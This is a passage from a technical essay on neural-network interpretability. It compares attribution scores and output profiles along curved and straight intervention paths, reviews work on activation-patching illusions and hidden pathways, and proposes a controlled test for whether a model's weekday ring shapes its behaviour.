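| Days 1 and 2, each | 0.48 | 0.29 |
| Days 0 and 3, each | 0.02 | 0.14 |
| Days 4 and 6, each | under 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Day 5 | under 0.01 | 0.04 |

The running totals on the two paths can have opposite signs. Day 1's logit falls by 4.23 in total on both the arc and the chord, but at the halfway point it has risen by 1.39 on the arc and fallen by 2.12 on the chord.

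The attributions show none of this. Each logit is linear in the activation, so its gradient is constant and each unit's score is its gradient times its total movement. For day 3's logit, the first unit scores 8.56 and the second 0.94 on the arc, on the chord and on every other path. Someone who compared only the scores would conclude that the path made no difference.

Unequal scores would be just as easy to misread. If the output metric is the log-probability of day 3, with the same network and paths, the total is still 9.50, but the scores are about 9.0 and 0.5 on the arc and 9.3 and 0.2 on the chord. This difference shows only that the softmax makes the two units interact.

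With angle and radius as the coordinates, the scores differ between paths even for a single logit. For Day 3's logit, the angle gets all 9.50 on the arc but only 2.92 on the chord, where the radius gets the other 6.58.

The profiles differ, but that is weak evidence that this model uses the circle, because it takes dot products and never computes an angle. The model predicts days 1 and 2 more confidently along the arc because the arc passes close to their positions. A path of three straight segments through those positions also gives each day a probability of 0.48 at the halfway point.

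Park, Nief and colleagues (2026), in *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, argue that the natural geometry of such a representation should reflect how the model turns it into behaviour. That seems right here. If we add a step that rescales the activation to length 1 before the dot products, the halfway point of the chord lands exactly on the halfway point of the arc. The chord then produces the same outputs as the arc in the same order, only at a different speed. The days haven't moved, but the advantage of the curved route has disappeared. (In a real model the ring occupies a few dimensions of a much larger space, so rescaling would usually remove only part of the difference.)

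### Jumps without a curve

One argument for curved routes is that the straight line makes the model's answer jump. Straight lines between unrelated activations often do that too.

In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) replaced the last word's activation after the first layer with blends of the activations from two prompts. One pair was "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same sentence ending in "was in". As the blend shifted from one prompt to the other, the output of Qwen2-0.5B hardly changed at first, then changed abruptly, then stayed nearly constant. Between "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", the output changed almost evenly.

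They repeated this with 1,000 pairs of unrelated prompts. The typical jump was sharper in larger models and became sharper during training, while randomly initialized models changed almost linearly. Most of the model families they tested behaved this way, but Gemma did not. Models therefore learn these jumps, but no ordered series of concepts lies between "very" and "in". A jump on the line from Monday to Thursday is weak evidence for a ring unless it is larger than the jumps between equally distant activations with no ring to cut across.

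Jumps also make the scores harder to compute, because a sum over widely spaced points can miss the short stretch of the path that contributes nearly all of the attribution.

More recent work suggests that these flat regions are characteristic of natural activations. In *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026) moved activations around circles centred on zero and measured how quickly the resulting activations changed a few layers later. When a circle passed through two natural activations, each lay in its own region of slow change, with a barrier of fast change between them. Artificial activations with the same mean and covariance usually shared one slow region. The height of the barrier alone distinguished natural pairs from artificial ones with an AUROC of 0.94 to 0.996, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

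The artificial activations also behaved more like natural ones as they passed through later layers. Finlayson and colleagues interpret this as error correction. If they are right, an activation far from any natural one can still lead to a sensible output, because later layers correct it. Sensible outputs along a path would then be poor evidence that the path stayed among natural activations.

Finlayson and colleagues also tested whether the regions matter for behaviour. Adding a fixed vector to a Llama model's activations on English text makes the model continue in Chinese. They predicted that the vector would work better if they adjusted its strength for each token so that the activation landed at the slowest point of the neighbouring region. On web text, the share of Chinese tokens rose from 74.8% with the best single strength to 77.9% with per-token strengths, and the share of clearly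 non-Chinese tokens fell from 8.2% to 6.6%.

The gain is small, but it is good evidence because only the stopping point changed, not the direction. However, it concerns regions defined by how later layers respond, which are a different kind of geometry from the weekday ring, which describes where natural activations lie.

### The right answer by the wrong route

Interventions can also mislead by creating states that the model never enters. In the seven-day model, combining the first unit's value from day 3 with the second unit's value from day 0 gives $(-0.90, 0)$. This activation points exactly between days 3 and 4, and the model gives each of them a probability of 0.48, even though the original activations were for days 0 and 3.

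Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, prove that this kind of patching eventually leaves the natural region unless that region is a box aligned with the units. They also found that several common methods produce unnatural states. They call a departure harmless if it doesn't affect later computation, and pernicious if it activates a hidden pathway, a part of the network that is inactive on natural inputs. In a small circuit they built, adding the average difference between two classes to an activation from one class changes the circuit's answer to the other class. For one of the two starting activations, the change comes entirely from a unit that is inactive on every natural example.

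The best-known case of this problem involves patching along a single direction. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, describe a network that copies its input $x$ through three hidden units:

$$h = (x, \; 0, \; x), \qquad y = 2h_2 + h_3$$

The third unit carries the signal. The first has no effect on the output, and the second is always 0. Now patch from an input $x'$ along the direction $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$, which leaves out the third unit entirely. The new activation is

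$$\left(\frac{x + x'}{2}, \; \frac{x' - x}{2}, \; x\right)$$

and the output is exactly $x'$. The patch works perfectly because it uses the variation in the useless first unit to switch on the second.

Comparing path-integrated scores along two lines shows that the patch worked through a unit whose activation never changes on real inputs. On the straight line between the two natural activations, the third unit gets the whole change of $x' - x$ and the others get 0. On the line from the original activation to the patched one, the second unit gets all of it.

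However, this diagnosis depends on the choice of axes. If we replace the first two units with the directions $(1,1,0)/\sqrt{2}$ and $(1,-1,0)/\sqrt{2}$, the scores on the natural path are $x'-x$ for the first direction, $-(x'-x)$ for the second, and $x'-x$ for the third unit. The suspicious direction now gets the same score as the genuine one. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the distinction is artificial in their toy network, but argue that it is more meaningful in a real model with separate components.

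A direction in one MLP layer of GPT-2 small was trained to control which name the model prefers in the IOI task. Patching along it reduced the logit difference between the two names by 46.7%, whereas patching the whole layer increased it by 8%. Removing the part of the direction that cannot affect the layer's output shrank the reduction to 13.5%. Patching along a direction in the residual stream reduced the logit difference much more, by 140.7% before the removal and 127.5% after it.

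In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object to calling this an illusion and regard such effects as facts about distributed representations. They also apply the removal test to the third unit, the toy network's genuine direction, and find that it keeps only 20% of its effect.

That figure depends on leaving the shortened direction at its reduced length. By the same calculation, the suspicious direction keeps 40% of its effect, more than the genuine one. If we rescale the shortened directions to length 1, as patching along a direction normally requires, both keep their full effect. Either way, the removal test fails to identify the genuine direction in this network, so the objection still holds. Wu and colleagues also note that the trained direction in GPT-2 changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases. Makelov and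 colleagues had already argued that several components contribute to the task, so one of them can matter without changing the answer on its own.

### Staying close to natural activations is not enough

One safeguard is to reject any intervention that lands far from natural activations. Liu and Chen (2026) tested this safeguard in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* by planting hidden pathways in four language models. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt, so the models behaved as before. Switching the pathways off after an intervention showed whether its effect had depended on them.

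Distance to the nearest natural activation was a poor way to detect successes that relied on a planted pathway. When the task was to choose "he" or "she", its AUROC was below 0.5 in every model, because the misleading interventions were typically closer to natural activations than the genuine ones. This is a problem for curved steering, which controls this distance by following a curve through natural activations.

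Liu and Chen's alternative is to rerun the intervention while keeping each MLP neuron in the later layers within the range it shows on natural prompts with the same answer, and to measure how much of the model's preference disappears. This test identified misleading successes with an AUROC of 0.82 to 1.00 when the planted pathways pushed neurons out of their usual ranges. It did much worse in the three larger models, at 0.39 to 0.70, when every neuron stayed in range and only their combination was unnatural.

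In the unmodified models, at most 0.8% of successful standard interventions depended heavily on out-of-range activity. This is reassuring only about hidden pathways that rely on such activity, because the same threshold detected at most 2.6% of the planted cases in which every neuron stayed in range.

Trained interventions need the most care. Liu and Chen used distributed alignment search (DAS), which adjusts a direction until patching along it gives the desired output. On the "he" or "she" task, 81% to 100% of DAS's successes used the planted pathways when these were out-of-range. The reverse search by Wurgaft's team carries a similar risk. Restricting it to directions with a lot of natural variation may have helped, but some of Liu and Chen's planted pathways responded to such directions.

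### A test that uses both kinds of evidence

Any convincing test has to separate the shape of the curve from other things that differ between the routes. Here is what the seven-day model predicts halfway along five paths from day 0 to day 3:

| Path | Days 1 and 2, each | Most likely answer |
|---|---|---|
| Arc | 0.48 | Days 1 and 2 |
| Three straight segments through days 1 and 2 | 0.48 | Days 1 and 2 |
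| Chord | 0.29 | Days 1 and 2 |
| An equally long arc that bulges into an unused dimension | 0.29 | Days 1 and 2 |
| The arc reflected across the chord | 0.003 | Day 5, at 0.56 |

All five paths give the same attributions for day 3's logit, but their profiles differ, and each comparison tests something different. The segmented path is the control that the weekday steering experiment lacked. The two other arcs have the same length and curvature as the real arc but leave the ring, so they test whether any detour of that length would work as well.

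In a language model, the test could go as follows:

1. **Fit the curve on half of the prompts and check it on the other half.** Sood (2025), in *One Concept at a Time*, uses a similar check for flat subspaces, along with others that can rule out a clean subspace before anyone estimates an effect. A curve whose shape changes between halves should end the test here.
2. **Fix the endpoints, the layer, the output metric and the paths.** Every path should start and end at the same two activations and replace the same part of the model's state. The controls should also include straight lines between unrelated activations the same distance apart, to show how large a jump to expect without a ring.
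3. **Write down the predictions.** For example, Tuesday and then Wednesday should become the most likely answer along the ring, and the ring should beat the segmented path by a stated margin. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) treats a patching result as an average over a specified population of intervention tests. Here that means choosing the pairs of days, the prompts and their weights before seeing any results.
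4. **Measure the profiles with forward passes.** The outputs should be compared in the order they occur as well as by $t$, because two paths can produce the same sequence at different speeds. Summed gradients at the same points should reproduce each profile, which checks the attribution code.
5. **Find out which later units carry the effect.** As the steered layer moves along a path, each later layer traces a path of its own, and the conductance formula can score its units. Units that score highly under steering but hardly move between natural prompts are candidates for a hidden pathway. Keeping later units within their natural ranges then tests whether the profile survives without them.
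6. **Repeat the test on new prompts and at other layers.** *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) also recommends control interventions that patch unrelated states.

In this test, attribution can show where a surprising profile comes from, which forward passes alone don't reveal, but it can't establish whether the ring matters.

Some results should count against the claim that the curve shapes behaviour. If the segmented path does as well as the ring, that is evidence that the seven positions matter, but little evidence about the shape between them. If the ring's advantage disappears when later units are kept within their natural ranges, the advantage may depend on activity that ordinary prompts never cause, although later layers can also compensate for the restriction and distort the result. If the advantage appears only near the output, it may reflect how the model converts a finished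 answer into words.

The test would be most informative for a quantity with real intermediate values, such as the mean that Sarfati and colleagues steered, because we can then use the model's own behaviour to make the prediction for the middle of the path.
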